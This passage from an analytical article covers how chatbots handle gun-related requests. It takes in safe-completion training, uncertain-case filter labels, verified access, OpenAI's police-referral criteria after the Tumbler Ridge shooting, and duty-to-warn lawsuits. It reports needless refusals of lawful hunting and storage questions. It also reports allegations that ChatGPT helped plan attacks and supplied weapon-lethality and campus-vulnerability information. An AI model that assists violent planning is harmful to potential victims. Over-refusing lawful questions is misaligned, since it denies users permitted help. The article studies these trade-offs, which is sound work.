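Repeated audits matter because companies keep changing their models, and a change meant to improve one thing can weaken another. A useful audit would report, for each language, the threats the filter missed and how often it flagged lawful questions about guns.

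### Alternatives to plain refusal

#### Safe completions

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to answer or decline based mostly on whether the request looks harmful. In August 2025, with the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completion training, which rewards the model for giving the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score.

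The invented scores below are for a question about how a type of explosive works, asked without any stated purpose.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with no usable details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Multiplication prevents helpfulness from making up for an unsafe answer. If the method added the two scores, the full instructions would score 1.0, nearly as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. With multiplication, they score 0, and the general explanation scores much higher than the refusal.

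OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model, trained this way, was both safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. The gains were largest on questions that could serve good or bad purposes, and the remaining unsafe answers tended to be less severe. OpenAI similarly aims to answer neutral questions about violence without giving detailed instructions.

The approach works best when an answer has a harmless part and a dangerous part. A student can learn why an explosive is unstable without being given a recipe. But if someone asks which of two guns to use, the dangerous part may be the name of the gun, and removing it would leave no useful answer. The model must then either help or refuse based on the conversation, as it would with refusal training.

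ChatGPT still assisted in most of its responses in the CCDH test, months after GPT-5's launch, so safe-completion training had evidently not solved the problem. Some of those responses may have been partial answers that OpenAI would consider acceptable, but the published figures don't count these separately.

#### A label between safe and unsafe

A filter can also have a label for uncertain cases, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial", so that developers can choose how each application handles them. The chatbot might answer without operational detail, ask what the user wants to do, or send the exchange to a larger filter.

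Suppose the filter in the base-rate example calls only the highest-scoring of its 509,500 flagged exchanges unsafe, and that this group contains 6,000 harmful and 20,000 harmless exchanges. The other 3,500 harmful and 480,000 harmless exchanges get the middle label. Precision rises from 1.9% across all flags to 23% in the unsafe group, and the 480,000 harmless exchanges get a cautious answer instead of a block.

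The drawback is that 3,500 harmful exchanges also get a cautious answer. This matters little if the answer contains no weapons advice, but the middle label weakens the filter if the chatbot gives a warning and then the advice.

Asking about the user's purpose has a similar limit, since an attacker can lie. The reply may still clarify an ambiguous request, and a hunter loses less time answering a question than arguing with a refusal. But the filter should not ignore an earlier threat because the user gives a plausible explanation.

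#### Verified access

A company can loosen its restrictions for professionals after checking who they are. OpenAI announced such a programme for vetted life-science organisations in 2025. This suits biology fairly well, because the people who need detailed information about dangerous pathogens are few and mostly work for institutions that a company can check. A toxicologist whose questions a filter keeps blocking can apply once instead of rephrasing each one.

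Gun owners are far more numerous and often have no employer or professional body to vouch for them. A licence would show that someone may own a gun, but not what they intend to do with it. Verification would also make the privacy complaint worse, because users would have to give a company an identity document. Verification might suit police armourers or licensed dealers who want technical detail. For ordinary questions about hunting or storage, a filter that rarely blocks them is a better solution than asking millions of people for documents.

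Any verified account should still have a crisis mode, because a person can pass an identity check and later threaten to kill someone, and thieves can steal accounts.

### When should a company call the police?

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for referral since the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In a 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it "may refer" a case if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Reviewers examined Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and decided it did not meet the company's threshold.

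OpenAI told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a February 2026 letter that it had made its criteria for referring accounts to the police more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. OpenAI wrote that if it discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under these rules.

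By April OpenAI was saying that it notifies the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The standard sounds much like the old one, but the company now accepts less explicit evidence that a case meets it. This public statement is weaker than a rule that someone else can enforce, and the prosecutors object that the company still has no mandatory policy on alerting the police.

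The claim about Van Rootselaar's account also benefits from hindsight, because a company can always write criteria that would have caught a known attacker. The harder test is how many other accounts meet the same criteria and how many of those belong to dangerous people. OpenAI's April statement gives neither number. After the letter, Global News asked exactly when the company had made the changes. The date matters because once the new criteria applied, OpenAI could have reassessed accounts it had already closed. The company did promise to work on transparency about its reports to the police.

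Canadian ministers said they would legislate through planned bills on privacy and online harms if OpenAI did not change its protocols, The Logic reported. Owen and Hayes (2026) argued for immediate action to bring chatbots under the online harms law in a memo to two ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. Solomon then asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman (2026) in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

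Such a review could find dangerous people whom the old criteria missed. It would also apply a looser standard to a large pool of mostly false alarms, if the base-rate example applies here. Some messages would be too old to show an imminent threat, though reviewers could check what the user had written since.

#### The privacy objection

Many users did not expect anyone to read their chats, and the 2025 announcement made some of them furious, as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. They objected that automated systems scan conversations they consider private, and that a human reviewer's judgement can bring the police to someone's home.

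Wrongly referring a user to the police can do far more damage than a refusal. An innocent person may face questioning, a search or a frightening encounter with armed officers. Referral can also discourage people from talking about violent thoughts. If an angry user stays silent out of fear of the police, the chatbot can't try to calm him down, and reviewers get no warning. Nobody knows how often this happens, because chat logs don't show what users chose not to say.

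But a person who might be shot has at least as strong an interest in safety as the user has in privacy. Therapists already follow rules that put serious danger ahead of confidentiality. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against referrals based on weak evidence than against referrals in general.

A company also has options short of calling the police. OpenAI's parental controls can notify parents when reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager, but they don't show parents the conversation. OpenAI has also planned a "trusted contact" for adults, someone the user chooses in advance. These tools suit self-harm better than violence towards others, because a would-be attacker can decline to name anyone or may live with the intended victim. When someone needs help but has committed no crime, a company could also turn to the mental health crisis teams that the prosecutors mentioned.

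### What the law may require

American law already requires some people to warn others about a danger. In the *Tarasoff* case, a family sued a university after a patient of one of its therapists killed their daughter. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a particular person when they have solid grounds to think a patient seriously threatens that person (Fortune, 2026). Those steps can include warning the person or notifying the police. Most states now recognise some version of this duty.

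A court that extended the duty to chatbot companies would have to resolve three questions, and the two groups of lawsuits over shootings differ on them:

- **Relationship.** A therapist has a professional relationship with a patient, and OpenAI denies that it is in a similar position. The California plaintiffs can reply that people confide in ChatGPT in much the same way, and that OpenAI employs staff to assess threats.
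- **Knowledge.** OpenAI's reviewers had read conversations from Van Rootselaar's first account, so the company knew something about the danger. In the Florida State University case, Law360 reports, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned.
- **An identifiable victim.** The *Tarasoff* duty protects a particular person. OpenAI stresses how many of Van Rootselaar's messages mention neither the school nor any plaintiff. The plaintiffs say she had identified herself to ChatGPT as a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town, which would at least have told the police where to look.

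On these points the California plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument for a duty to warn, but the court has not yet ruled on OpenAI's motion to dismiss and may decide that this kind of company has no such duty.

In their amended complaint of 8 December, the plaintiffs also suggest a motive for OpenAI's alleged refusal to report the account. According to ABC News, they say that reporting it would have forced the company to hand over chat logs showing ChatGPT's part in the planning. OpenAI denies that it kept quiet to protect its reputation or valuation. If a court accepted the allegation, it would be a strong argument for letting someone outside the company set or check the threshold for referral.

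Holding companies responsible only for threats they know about could discourage them from reviewing conversations. To prevent this, lawmakers could require a reasonable level of review, but they would then have to decide how many innocent conversations reviewers should read.

Other claims concern the chatbot's answers and how OpenAI described its product. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in early June 2026. Foushee's office calls it the first such suit by a state. Uthmeier accuses the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety and designing an addictive product. He also alleges that ChatGPT gave information about past mass shootings, the lethality of weapons and times when a campus was vulnerable, according to Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *AI Report* (2026). A claim that a company misled its customers does not require proof that it should have called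 the police. A survivor of the Florida State University shooting filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

Gun owners have an unusual perspective on these cases because gun makers have long argued that they should not pay for crimes committed with their products. The April article in Bearing Arms says there is a strong argument for treating an attack planned with ChatGPT as misuse for which the developer is not responsible. But it also says that selling a product is very different from giving advice on how to carry out a mass shooting. A chatbot produces a new answer after each message, so its developer has a chance, which a gun maker lacks, to stop helping a user who talks about killing people.

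*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a post from a Minnesota law journal, notes that courts have yet to decide how far existing law covers such cases. Whatever they decide, companies will face more legal pressure over missed threats than over false alarms, because victims' families can sue for large sums, while a hunter who gets a needless refusal has lost too little to make suing worthwhile. A company that considered only its legal costs would therefore make its filter stricter than one that also considered the harm to lawful users.
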